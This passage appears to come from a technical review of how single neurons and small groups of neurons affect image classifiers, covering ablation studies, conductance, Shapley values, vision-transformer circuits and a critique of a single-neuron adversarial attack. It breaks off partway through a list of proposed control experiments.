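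Chance is a bigger problem for Zhou and colleagues' experiment on groups of neurons. For each class, they removed neurons from one layer one at a time, each time choosing the neuron whose removal lowered the class's accuracy most. On average, removing the first 5 neurons lowered accuracy by about 28 points and removing the first 10 lowered it by over 40, while removing random neurons made almost no difference. But choosing the most harmful removal among 256 neurons also favours neurons that look important by chance, and the random neurons were not selected this way. Zhou and colleagues describe only one set of validation images, so they presumably used the same images to choose the neurons and to measure the drop in accuracy. Under the 4% assumption, with 200 images per class, this selection alone could account for around 15 of the 28 points.

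### Twenty neurons for ski resorts

In 2020, Bau and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking the neurons on training images and measuring the drop in accuracy on validation images. In the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16, the four neurons that matter most for "ski resort" respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

The experiment measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of how often the network recognises ski resorts and how often it labels other scenes as something else. Random guessing scores 50%.

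| Neurons removed | Balanced accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Balanced accuracy understates the damage. A network choosing among 365 labels rarely labels another scene a ski resort, so the second rate is probably close to 100% in the first three rows. If so, the network recognised about 63% of ski resorts when intact, about 28% without the top 4 neurons, and about 7% without the top 20. Zhou and colleagues' class accuracy drop would then be about 35 points for the top 4 neurons.

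The more surprising result is in the last row, where 492 of the layer's 512 neurons were removed. The network could then hardly classify scenes, but could still tell ski resorts from other places almost as well as before. Bau and colleagues also found that removing some of the least important neurons slightly improved the score for ski resorts.

They repeated the experiment for every class, with a different set of 20 neurons each time. Removing a class's top 20 neurons lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average. Keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 points. So the network relies on a small group of neurons for each class, not only for ski resorts.

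A group of 20 neurons is still very different from a single neuron. Giving each of the 365 classes its own 20 neurons would take 7,300 neurons, but the layer has 512, so the average neuron must be in the top 20 for about 14 classes.

### Interpretable neurons matter to many classes

Bau and colleagues found that neurons important to many classes tended to be easier to understand, in that they matched a visual concept closely, while neurons important to one class or none tended to match poorly. They scored the match by how well the image regions where a neuron is most active overlap with the regions that another program labels as a particular object, object part, material or colour. They counted a neuron as important to a class if it was among the four most important neurons for that class.

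This makes sense for a network that recognises scenes by what is in them. Places365 has no label for airplanes, but it has "airfield", "airport terminal", "hangar", "landing deck" and "runway". A neuron that detects airplanes helps with several of these labels, and VGG-16 developed one during training. Similarly, snow is evidence for many outdoor scenes, and beds for several kinds of room. Objects that people have words for often appear in many places, so a neuron that detects one is useful for many classes.

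The scoring method may also contribute. Its list of concepts includes objects, parts, materials and colours, but not whole scenes. A neuron that responded to everything about ski resorts and nothing else would match no concept on the list, so it would get a low score even if a person could easily understand it.

Class selectivity and interpretability are therefore different properties, contrary to Morcos and Barrett's web article. The selectivity formula doesn't separate them well either. Suppose a neuron responds equally strongly to 10 snowy scenes and not at all to the other 355. Its average response over all classes but the top one is still close to zero, so its selectivity is 0.95, almost the same as for a neuron that responds to only one scene. With so many classes, a neuron with high selectivity may respond to one class or to ten. Zhou and colleagues' results are consistent with the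 two properties being different, because a neuron's match with a visual concept predicted its largest class drop less well than its class selectivity did.

### Small networks and backup neurons

How much one neuron matters also depends on how many others there are. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a handwritten-digit classifier with only 20 neurons in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second. It classified 94.6% of the test digits correctly. Removing the most important neuron in the first layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 points overall and by more than 80 points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Removing another neuron lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, mostly because the network stopped recognising the digit 1. Four of the 20 neurons made hardly any difference when removed.

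Removing a neuron sometimes improved accuracy on particular classes. In one case, overall accuracy fell by 25.4 points but accuracy on the digit 5 rose by 5.7. Zhou and colleagues had also seen small gains in classes with no obvious connection to the removed neuron. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) describes the same effect in an audio network, where switching off 26 neurons associated with both classical music and jazz improved recognition of country and pop.

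Meyes and colleagues also removed neurons in pairs. Removing a pair usually did more damage than the two single removals added together, which suggests that each neuron can partly compensate for the loss of the other. Testing one neuron at a time misses this, because if two neurons carry the same information, removing just one has no effect and both look unimportant.

Testing larger components one at a time can also understate their importance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) studies an image classifier whose "Mamba" blocks adjust their processing to each image. Freezing these adjustments in a single block lowered accuracy by at most 0.23 points, but freezing them in all the blocks together did between a fifth and a third as much damage as disabling the blocks completely.

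### Selective neurons in ResNet-50

Ranadive, Thakurdesai, Morcos and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied selectivity again in ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. They removed neurons from one part of the network at a time, either in random order or starting with the most selective. Removing selective neurons did less damage than removing random ones in the early and middle parts, as in the 2018 study, but more damage in the last part.

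The result for the last part differs from that of Morcos and colleagues, who found no relationship in late layers, possibly because Ranadive and colleagues removed neurons cumulatively. If each selective neuron supports a few classes, removing many of them damages many classes. Together these losses noticeably lower the overall average, even if each one is too small to notice alone.

Ranadive and colleagues also ran the test at different stages of training. Selectivity rose sharply during the first few passes through the training images and then declined in the early and middle parts of the network. Removing selective neurons from these parts did more damage at the start of training than later. The researchers suggest that such neurons begin as crude shortcuts that the network eventually stops relying on, and that those in a finished network are left over from early training. Ablation can't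 show whether a network needed to develop selective neurons at all, so Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, trained networks to have more or fewer of them.

Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, changed the activations of neurons instead of removing them. They fitted a linear formula that converts the activations of a ResNet-50's 2,048 penultimate neurons into the numbers from which StyleGAN-XL generates a realistic image. They could then raise or lower one neuron's activation, generate the resulting image, and give it to the classifier. Changing one neuron altered the colour of a dog, for example, or the length of its snout.

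Researchers tested every neuron in an image classifier on five dog breeds, using 100 generated images per breed. They called a neuron relevant to a breed if changing it moved the classifier's probability for that breed by more than 0.15 on average. Some neurons were relevant to one breed and a few to several, and changing one of the shared neurons could change the predicted label. No neurons were relevant to border collies, so the number of relevant neurons varies even between similar classes.

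This is weaker evidence about single neurons than direct ablation. The classifier processes the image StyleGAN-XL generates from the beginning, and a longer snout changes the activations of many neurons besides the one the researchers adjusted. The experiment shows that the feature linked to a neuron can change the label, but not that the neuron does so alone.

### Vision transformers

Vision transformers also tolerate the loss of a few neurons, with some exceptions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, removed one neuron from every layer at once, or 12 neurons in a base-sized network. They chose the neurons separately for each ImageNet picture, looking for the set that contributed most to the probability of the correct label. For comparison, they also removed the most active neuron in each layer.

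| Network | Change in accuracy without the most active neurons | Change without the most influential neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | +0.07 points | −2.40 points |
| ViT-B-32 | −0.15 points | −3.81 points |
| ViT-L-32 | +0.16 points | −5.28 points |
| MAE-B-16 | −2.80 points | −26.50 points |

This is a demanding test because the researchers used the correct label to pick the neurons that supported it most. The first three networks still lost only a few points. MAE-B-16 has almost the same structure as ViT-B-16, but it learned to fill in hidden parts of images before learning to classify them. It lost about eleven times as much accuracy. How much a network relies on a few neurons therefore seems to depend partly on how it was trained, though one network of this kind is weak evidence. The comparison also shows that high activation is a poor sign of a neuron's importance.

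Removing a larger group of neurons can have a much greater effect if the group is well chosen. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) traces connected sets of neurons that represent a visual concept. In vision transformers, removing these sets lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, while removing the same number of random components lowered it by 0.81 points.

Some neurons are unimportant because they never activate. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) counts a neuron as dead if its activation stays below 0.01 on every test image. In the layers studied, 5.3% of the neurons in ViT-B/16 and 6.6% of those in ViT-L/32 were dead, compared with none in three convolutional networks. In ViT-L/16, every neuron in the last block was dead, and deleting the whole block did not change accuracy.

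At the other extreme, some networks depend heavily on a few activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) also examines CLIP ViT-L, a vision transformer trained to match images with captions, and finds a handful of activations far larger than the rest. Setting the two largest to zero in one layer greatly reduced ImageNet accuracy, but replacing them with their average values barely reduced it.

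### Predicting importance without removing anything

Removing every neuron in turn takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for quicker ways to estimate the effect. Zhou and colleagues found that the sum of the absolute values of a neuron's incoming weights was a reasonable guide to both the drop in overall accuracy and the largest drop in accuracy for any single class. A neuron's selectivity was a guide only to the largest single-class drop.

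Size is much less informative for individual weights. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, set single weights to zero in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet. They use "neuron" to mean a single connection, whereas Zhou and colleagues removed whole filters. The largest 10% of weights and the 10% that mattered most for accuracy overlapped by at most 25%, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The two results are compatible because a filter's total combines hundreds or thousands of weights, and it can be informative even if most of the individual weights are not.

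As networks grow, a neuron's selectivity may better predict what happens when it is removed. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for neurons that respond in nearly the same way in separately trained networks, including vision models with up to 5 billion weights. A network with ten times as many neurons had roughly three to five times as many of these shared neurons. The shared neurons also became more selective with size, while the rest still responded to mixtures of things. If selective neurons in these models behave like those in AlexNet, removing one should damage a few classes and leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. This is only a prediction, because Dravid and colleagues identified the shared neurons by comparing activations, without removing any.

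## Finding the few neurons behind a prediction

A neuron's selectivity or total weight is one number for the whole dataset, but different images can depend on different neurons. Attribution methods divide the credit for a single prediction, or for the network's accuracy, among the network's neurons. Researchers usually check the result by ablation, since removing the neurons with the most credit should change the predicted label.

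### Why activations and gradients mislead

The simplest score for a neuron is its activation. But a ReLU activation is never negative, so it can't show whether the neuron supports or opposes the label. In the toy airplane network, "wheel" was more active than "sky", yet "wheel" counted against the label and "sky" counted for it.

Multiplying the activation by the gradient solves the problem of sign. The gradient is the rate at which the logit changes as the neuron's activation rises, and it can be negative. The product estimates how much the logit would fall if the activation dropped to zero, assuming the rate stays constant. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) gives two small examples in which the rate changes.

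In the first example, a network computes y = 2x and outputs min(y, 1). When x is 1, y is 2 and the output is 1. Changing y slightly doesn't change the output, so the gradient and the neuron's score are both zero, even though the output would be 0 without the neuron. Researchers call this saturation. In the second example, the output is max(y − 1, 0). If y is 1.1, the output is 0.1 and the gradient is 1, so the score is 1.1, eleven times the output.

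Both of the paper's examples contain a small error, but the problems they illustrate are real. The first example has "max" where it should have "min", and the second uses an input just below 1, where the gradient is actually zero.

### Conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues avoid both problems by following the neuron over its whole range. They start from a baseline with no information in it, such as a black image, and fade in the real image in small steps. At each step, they multiply the change in the neuron's activation by the gradient at that point, and then they add up the products. The total is the neuron's conductance:

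$$\mathrm{Cond}(y) = \int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Here y is the neuron's activation, F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 (the baseline, x′) to 1 (the real image, x). The first fraction is how strongly the output responds to the neuron, and the second is how fast the neuron's activation changes as α increases. The paper gives the second fraction as an equivalent sum over all the pixel values. If a neuron outputs a map, its conductance is the sum of the conductances at all positions.

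In the capped example, y rises from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 until y reaches 1 and zero after that, so the conductance is 1, which is the whole output. In the other example, the gradient is zero until y reaches 1 and then 1 for the last 0.1 of the rise, so the conductance is 0.1, which is also correct.

These sums are correct because conductance has a property called completeness. The conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline. Each layer accounts for the full difference, so adding conductances across layers would count it more than once.

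In the penultimate layer, the gradient of a logit is the neuron's weight, so conductance is the weight times the change in activation from the baseline. Dhamdhere and colleagues compute conductance for the logit of the predicted class, but the label depends on the margin, so a neuron that works against the label can still have positive conductance. If the toy network's neurons are all at zero on a black baseline image, "wheel" has a conductance of 1.5 × 0.2 = +0.3 for "airplane", even though it raises the rival's logit by seven times as much. Its conductance for the margin would be −1.8.

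The choice of baseline also affects how much credit a neuron gets. A neuron that responds to darkness is already active on a black baseline image, so it may get little credit when the network recognises a black dog.

### Changing a label with 3.7 neurons

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on GoogLeNet with 100 ImageNet validation images. For each image, they ranked the 5,484 neurons in nine of the network's layers by conductance and removed the highest-ranked ones. On average, removing 3.7 neurons was enough to change the label. Only 3 images needed more than 10 removals, and none needed more than 16.

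So a label can depend on less than 0.1% of the neurons examined. But the ranking differed for each image, and the test counted any change of label, including from wrong to right.

For comparison, the researchers used an older score called internal influence. It averages the gradient along the same path from the baseline but does not account for how the neuron changes. If the output equals the neuron's value and both fall from 0 to −1, internal influence is still +1. Removing the 10 neurons with the highest internal influence changed the label of only 5 of the 100 images.

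They did not run this test with gradient times activation, which would have been a stronger baseline. In a separate test, they removed neurons one at a time and compared each score with the resulting fall in the predicted class's logit. Gradient times activation predicted the fall better than conductance did. They consider this an artefact, because removing a single neuron is a small change and a gradient measures the effect of small changes. That explanation is fair, but it also means conductance is not the best choice for predicting the effect of removing one neuron.

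The better evidence for conductance comes from a different task. The researchers took sets of five ImageNet labels, such as five dog breeds, and used each score to choose a few neurons. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the labels apart using only those neurons. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Score | Correlation with the effect of removal | Accuracy with 5 neurons | Accuracy with 20 neurons |
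|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 46.5% | 60.5% |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 68.9% | 87.8% |

The accuracies are averages over four sets of labels, with about 20 test images per label. Conductance leads clearly with 5 neurons, but with 20 it leads gradient times activation by only about three points. Activation performs worst in every column.

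### Sharing out credit with Shapley values

Conductance explains one prediction at a time, while Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, divide the whole network's accuracy among its neurons. They use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing.

Let N be the set of all neurons and V(S) the network's accuracy when only the neurons in a set S are working. Ghorbani and Zou switch off the others by fixing each at its average output, without retraining. The Shapley value of neuron i is

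$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{|N|-1}{|S|}}$$

The numerator is the accuracy gained by adding neuron i to the set S. The formula averages this gain over all sets of the same size, and then over all sizes.

The Shapley value divides up the accuracy of the full network minus whatever accuracy remains with every neuron switched off, which is close to zero on ImageNet. It is the only formula that does this and also meets three conditions. A neuron that never makes a difference gets zero. Two neurons that are interchangeable in every set get the same value. If the performance measure is the sum of two others, such as accuracy on two groups of images, each neuron's value is the sum of its values under those two measures.

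A case with two neurons, a and b, shows why it helps to consider every set of neurons. Suppose the network classifies an image correctly as long as at least one of them is working. Removing either neuron alone changes nothing, so one-at-a-time ablation gives both a score of zero, even though the network fails when both are removed. The Shapley value averages what a neuron adds over every order in which the neurons can be switched on. Here the first neuron switched on adds 1 and the second adds nothing. Each neuron comes first in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of one half.

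Now suppose instead that the network needs both neurons.

| | Either neuron is enough | Both neurons are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy with a alone, or b alone | 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy with both | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from removing a alone | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of a | ½ | ½ |

The Shapley values are the same in both cases, but removing one neuron has no effect on accuracy in the first case and destroys it in the second. A high Shapley value therefore means that a neuron contributes to accuracy in some combinations of neurons, but removing that neuron alone may not reduce accuracy.

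### Estimating the values

Ghorbani and Zou's main test network was Inception-v3, a successor to GoogLeNet. It has 17,216 neurons, which can form more than 10^5,000 different sets, so nobody could compute the formula exactly.

Sampling makes it feasible to estimate each neuron's Shapley value. The researchers shuffle the neurons into a random order, remove them one by one, and record how much accuracy falls at each step. The average fall in accuracy when a neuron is removed, taken over many shuffles, is an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value.

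Most of those steps are unnecessary, because removing about 10% of Inception-v3's neurons at random is enough to ruin its accuracy. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, the algorithm stops and records zero for the remaining neurons in that shuffle. This early truncation makes the computation almost ten times faster. It also means that the estimates come almost entirely from networks missing at most about a tenth of their neurons.

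The last shortcut treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose which slot machines to keep trying. The algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound on each neuron's value. If both bounds are clearly above or below the 100th-highest estimate, it stops testing that neuron and samples the uncertain ones instead. In a smaller network, this took about 9% as many samples as plain sampling and produced nearly the same ranking.

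Even with these shortcuts, analyzing Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines, about as long as conductance took. The method is much better at finding the top neurons than at ranking the rest. The values have to add up to the network's accuracy of 74%, so the average neuron's value is about 0.004 percentage points, less than half the algorithm's error tolerance of 0.01 points.

### Removing the top neurons from Inception-v3

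Ghorbani and Zou estimated the values on half of ImageNet's validation images and measured the damage on the other half, so the choice of neurons doesn't inflate the damage.

| Neurons removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| 20 at random | 74% |
| The top 10 | 38% |
| The top 20 | 8% |
| The top 30 | about chance |

Twenty neurons are about 0.1% of the network. Many of the 100 highest-ranked neurons are in early layers, which detect simple patterns that can help identify nearly every class.

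The researchers also looked for neurons that matter to a single class, such as carousels, zebras, police vans or dumbbells, by replacing overall accuracy with the share of that class's images the network recognises. Removing the top 40 neurons for one of these four classes made the network much worse at recognising it but left overall accuracy about the same, partly because the researchers had first excluded the 20% of neurons that contributed most to overall accuracy. Removing the neurons with the highest Shapley values also harmed recognition of the class more than removing those ranked highest by the size of their weights, the size of their response, or the loss from removing each one alone. Shapley values would be expected to outperform that last ranking if other neurons can do the same job as a removed one.

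It took about twice as many removals to bring Inception-v3 down to chance when neurons were ranked by conductance instead of Shapley value. On carousels, the model still labelled 64% of images correctly after losing the top 10 neurons by conductance, but only 20% after losing the top 10 by Shapley value. With 20 neurons removed, the figures were 40% and 8%. There were only about 25 test images of carousels, so 8% is two images, but the gaps are too large to be explained by luck on a few images.

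The comparison favours Shapley values in one respect, because they measure contributions to accuracy, which is what the test measures, while conductance measures contributions to a logit. For overall accuracy, the researchers also averaged conductance over 100 images, whereas their Shapley estimates drew on 25,000. For carousels, both methods used 25 images. The results do establish that Shapley values are better for finding a small group of neurons whose removal ruins accuracy. The results are less relevant to explaining one image's label, which is what conductance was designed for.

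The Shapley method also works with other performance measures. Ghorbani and Zou used it to find neurons that help attacks succeed and neurons that make a face classifier less accurate for some groups of people.

### Why removing one neuron still does so little

A network's accuracy can depend heavily on just 20 neurons, even though removing any one neuron usually has almost no effect. This is partly because a researcher who removes neurons at random would hit one of those 20 only about once in 860 tries.

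Another part of the explanation is that accuracy depends only on the labels, and a label changes only when its margin falls below zero. Suppose a label has a margin of 3.5 and ten neurons each contribute 1 to that margin. Removing up to three of them leaves the label unchanged, but removing a fourth changes it. All ten therefore look unimportant when tested one at a time, even though none is specifically a backup for another. Backups increase the difference between removing neurons singly and removing them together, as Meyes and colleagues found when they removed pairs of neurons from their digit classifier.

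The results also depend on how researchers choose the group. Bau and colleagues removed the 20 neurons in a single late layer of VGG-16 that were most important for ski resorts, so overall accuracy barely fell. Ghorbani and Zou chose 20 from the entire network for their effect on all 1,000 classes. The conductance test used a new group for every image, so its average of 3.7 neurons doesn't imply that any fixed group of four would change most labels.

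Removing the top 10 neurons in Inception-v3 together lowers accuracy by an average of 3.6 points per neuron. One or two of them might noticeably lower accuracy if removed individually, which would make them exceptions to the rule that single neurons hardly affect overall accuracy.

### Neuron paths in vision transformers

Wang and colleagues first scored the neurons of vision transformers individually, with a method much like conductance. The top-scoring neurons in ViT-B-16 were in almost opposite layers to those in the similar MAE-B-16. The researchers argued that every layer should contain at least one important neuron, because information has to pass through every layer. They therefore looked for an "influential neuron path" with one neuron per layer. Their guess about how the network works is reasonable, but the search would return a path even if the guess were wrong.

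The search builds the path one layer at a time. In the first layer, it picks the neuron with the highest score. In the second, it picks the neuron that gives the highest joint score with the first, and so on to the last layer. The joint attribution score of N neurons is

$$\mathrm{JAS} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \bar{w}_n \int_{0}^{1} \sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{\partial F(\alpha \bar{w}_1, \ldots, \alpha \bar{w}_N)}{\partial w_l}\, d\alpha$$

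Here w̄_n is the actual activation of the path's nth neuron, and F is the probability of the correct class as the activations of all the chosen neurons rise together from zero to their actual values.

The formula is flawed because it multiplies the sum of the activations by the sum of the gradients, so each neuron's activation also gets multiplied by the other neurons' gradients. Suppose two neurons have activations of 1 and 3 and constant gradients of 2 and −1. Raising both activations from zero changes the output by 1 × 2 + 3 × (−1) = −1, but the joint score is (1 + 3) × (2 − 1) = +4. The published scores also show a problem. The average for ViT-L-32 is 1.0086, although no set of neurons can add more than 1 to a probability. MAE-B-16 has an average of only 0.0095, yet removing its path damaged it far more than any other model.

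The score still finds influential neurons. The accuracy losses in the previous section's table don't depend on the formula being right, and they were larger than those from an earlier path-finding method, influence patterns. Removing the neurons that method found lowered accuracy by only 0.50 to 1.41 points in the three ordinary ViTs and by 15.67 points in MAE-B-16. Doubling the activations of the path neurons raised accuracy by 2.04 to 7.28 points, while doubling those of the most active neurons lowered it slightly. Nobody could use this to improve a classifier, however, because finding the path requires knowing the correct label.

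Wang and colleagues also ran the reverse test. For each class, they kept the five neurons per layer that appeared most often in its paths and set all the others to zero. Accuracy was 54.1%, compared with 53.2% when they kept the five most active neurons instead, so using paths had almost no advantage. The test also gave the network information about the correct label, because the neurons they kept for each image were those of its true class.

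Some papers still use simpler scores. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) scores each neuron in the last block of a vision transformer by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the neuron's activation and its average, then selects the 50 most important neurons for each class. The score estimates the effect of replacing the activation with its average. It is quick to compute, but it still assumes that the gradient stays constant as the activation changes.

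A similar score worked well in a vision transformer that reconstructs radar images. In *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, Singh and Krishna (2026) studied speckle, a grainy noise that makes the reconstructions worse. They chose 64 of the 3,072 neurons in one layer by multiplying each neuron's change under noise by its gradient. Resetting these neurons to their noise-free values recovered 44.1% of the lost quality on new scenes, measured by correlation with the true image. Resetting the 36 neurons that responded most selectively to speckle made the reconstructions slightly worse. The network doesn't assign labels, but the result is further evidence that a neuron's strong response is a poor guide to its influence on the output.

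### Whether different searches find the same neurons

Much recent work looks for circuits, connected groups of neurons in several layers. *Granular Concept Circuits* builds them by setting a neuron to zero and checking which neurons in the next layer become less active. In four convolutional networks, removing an image's circuits lowered the logit from 18.2 to 9.6 on average, compared with 15.9 after removing the same number of random neurons. *NeurFlow* (2025) found a larger effect in GoogLeNet, where removing the "core" neurons in one late layer reduced accuracy to almost zero, while removing random ones changed it little.

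Circuits can also help explain a particular mistake. *Granular Concept Circuits* examines a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, that a ResNet-50 labelled as a soccer ball. One circuit responded to features of soccer balls, and another responded to black objects and dogs like the schipperke. Switching off the first circuit raised the logit for "schipperke", and so did doubling the activations in the second. This is good evidence that the soccer-ball features lowered the schipperke logit, but the experiment didn't measure the soccer-ball logit, so it doesn't show whether either change would correct the label.

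A harder problem is that the list of important neurons can depend on which images the researcher used. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) address this by repeating the search on many random subsets of the images and keeping only the neurons that nearly every search selects. They prove that these neurons would stay on the list if a limited number of images were added, removed or replaced. For example, if each subset leaves out 90% of the images on average and a neuron has to appear in more than 95% of the searches, it would stay on the list after any five such changes, at the chosen level of statistical confidence.

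The method was tested on two ResNets and a vision transformer. On unusual images, such as objects in unfamiliar settings, the stable circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41% fewer neurons. In the circuit for African crocodiles, the method kept a neuron for teeth and dropped one for birds. Stability doesn't guarantee relevance, though. If every crocodile photograph included a riverbank, the method would also keep a neuron for riverbanks.

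Repeated searches can also disagree because the network has several ways to reach the same label. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) searched for important connections between the larger components of vision transformers, their attention heads and fully connected blocks. In ViT-B, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough to recognise a class almost perfectly. When they repeated the search for the same class with different images, pairs of the resulting circuits shared 60% to 80% of their combined connections. They interpret the differences as redundancy, meaning that different sets of connections can do the same job. Some of the disagreement could equally come from the choice of images, the problem Anani and colleagues set out to solve.

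The most direct evidence of redundancy comes from language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) selects 12 influential neurons for each test case and changes every possible subset of them. In one case, the smallest subset that changed the answer had 4 neurons in one model, 7 in another and 8 in a third. Across all three models, changing all 12 neurons changed the answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, either of two minimal subsets with no shared neurons could change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. If image classifiers behave the same way, the few neurons that an attribution method finds behind a narrowly decided label are often one of several groups that could have changed it.

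## How adversarial images work through neurons

An altered pixel can affect the label only through the neurons in between, so every adversarial image works by changing activations. It is less clear how many neurons have to change. Suri and Evans built an attack that targets a single neuron, and its success rates are the main evidence that one sensitive neuron can be enough to fool a classifier.

### An attack aimed at one neuron

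Suri and Evans start with an image x and a neuron i in the penultimate layer. They calculate Δ, the smallest push to the neuron that changes the label, and work out what the network would output if someone added Δ to the neuron directly. Then they leave the network alone and search for a slightly altered image x′ that produces nearly the same output:

$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert D(x') - \tilde{D}^{i}_{\Delta(i,x)}(x) \rVert_2$$

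D stood for the label in the definition of Δ, but here it has to be a list of numbers, presumably the logits, because there is no distance between two labels. The search follows the gradient to adjust the pixels and keeps the total change within a limit, as PGD does.

In the earlier worked example, the logits for y, a and b were 8.0, 6.5 and 5.0, and neuron i's weights to them were 0.10, 0.40 and −0.20, which gave a Δ of +5. Adding 5 to the neuron's activation changes the logits to 8.5, 8.5 and 4.0, so y and a tie. The attack's target is an image that produces these three logits, and it succeeds with any image near that target that makes the logit for a slightly higher than the logit for y.

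For each image, the attack uses the neuron with the smallest Δ. Suri and Evans also tried the 4, 8 or 16 most sensitive neurons. They ran a separate search for each neuron and counted a success if any search changed the label. The table gives success rates under the L-infinity limit for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Network | 1 neuron | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | 16 neurons | PGD |
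|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 34.1% | 74.9% | 96.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks | 13.3% | 38.4% | 50.8% | 66.7% | 71.2% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity attacks | 15.7% | 33.2% | 41.2% | 47.9% | 50.7% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 98.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet, trained against L2 attacks | 34.9% | 48.1% | 50.8% | 52.4% | 66.5% |
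| ImageNet, trained against L-infinity attacks | 31.9% | 44.4% | 47.4% | 48.6% | 62.3% |

Targeting one neuron works almost as well as PGD on the ordinary ImageNet network, but the ordinary CIFAR-10 network requires 16 target neurons for this. Adversarial training makes both attacks less successful, and on ImageNet the neuron attack then succeeds much less often than PGD, even with 16 targets. The success rates for one neuron on the ordinary networks change little under the L2 limit, where they are 33.0% and 96.1%.

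Small differences between these rates don't mean much. For the ImageNet network trained against L2 attacks, the success rate under the L2 limit was 48.1% with 4 target neurons but 46.0% with 8. The 8 most sensitive neurons include those 4, so extra targets can't lower the rate unless the searches vary from run to run.

### Whether one neuron is enough

The high success rates don't show that one neuron's movement changed the label. The loss compares outputs, and the chosen neuron only defines the target output, which many different sets of activations can produce. In the worked example, the target requires changes of +0.5, +2.0 and −1.0 in the three logits. Suppose the layer has two other neurons, one with weights of 0.5, 0 and −1.0 and the other with weights of 0, 1.0 and 0. Raising the first by 1 and the second by 2 produces exactly these changes without moving neuron i.

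Real networks give the search much more freedom than this. The VGG-19 has 512 penultimate neurons but only 10 logits, so matching the target fixes 10 quantities and leaves at least 502 directions in which the activations can vary. The pixels limit which of these combinations are possible, but the loss does not favour the one in which only neuron i changes. Changing pixels usually changes the activations of many neurons.

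The best evidence against a special role for the chosen neuron comes from Suri and Evans themselves. They ran the attack on every neuron in the layer. Labels changed even when the attack targeted one of the hundred or so least sensitive neurons, whose activations barely vary from image to image. Those changes must have come mostly from the attack's effect on other neurons.

Among the more active neurons, attacks on the adversarially trained networks succeeded steadily less often as Δ rose. This suggests that sensitivity matters, but a large Δ can also make the target output harder to reach. For example, a neuron with weights of 0.9 to the current label and 1.0 to a rival class whose logit is 1.5 lower has a Δ of 15, so its target raises the two logits by 13.5 and 15. A neuron with weights of 0 and 1.0 to the same classes has a Δ of 1.5, so its target raises only the rival's logit, by 1.5.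 Both targets are ties between the two classes, but the first is about 13 times as far from the image's current logits. If the loss compares logits, this difference alone could make attacks on insensitive neurons fail more often.

The results with 16 targets come from 16 separate attempts to fool the network, so they don't show what happens when 16 neurons move together. If each attempt on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an independent 34.1% chance of success, at least one would succeed 81% of the time with 4 attempts, 96% with 8, and 99.9% with 16. The actual rates were 74.9%, 96.6% and 99.9%, so repetition can account for nearly all of the rise in success rate. The comparison with PGD is still reasonably fair, because PGD had 20 restarts per image.

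For the network trained against L-infinity attacks, the same calculation predicts a 93% success rate with 16 attempts, but the actual rate was 47.9%. PGD succeeded on only 50.7% of images, so about half the images seem to resist any attack within the limit, even with repeated attempts.

ImageNet differs from CIFAR-10 in ways that have little to do with neurons. Each image can be misclassified into 999 other classes instead of 9, and many of them are close, such as similar breeds of dog. An attack succeeds if any one of these classes scores higher than the current label. The ImageNet attack also chooses its neuron from 2,048 instead of 512, and although its limit per pixel value is half as large, it can alter 49 times as many values. Any of these differences, or the change of architecture, could explain the jump from 34.1% to 98.1%.

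Three control experiments would isolate the neuron.

- Run the network on a successful adversarial image, but hold the target neuron at its activation for the original image. If the original label returns, the attack needed that neuron.
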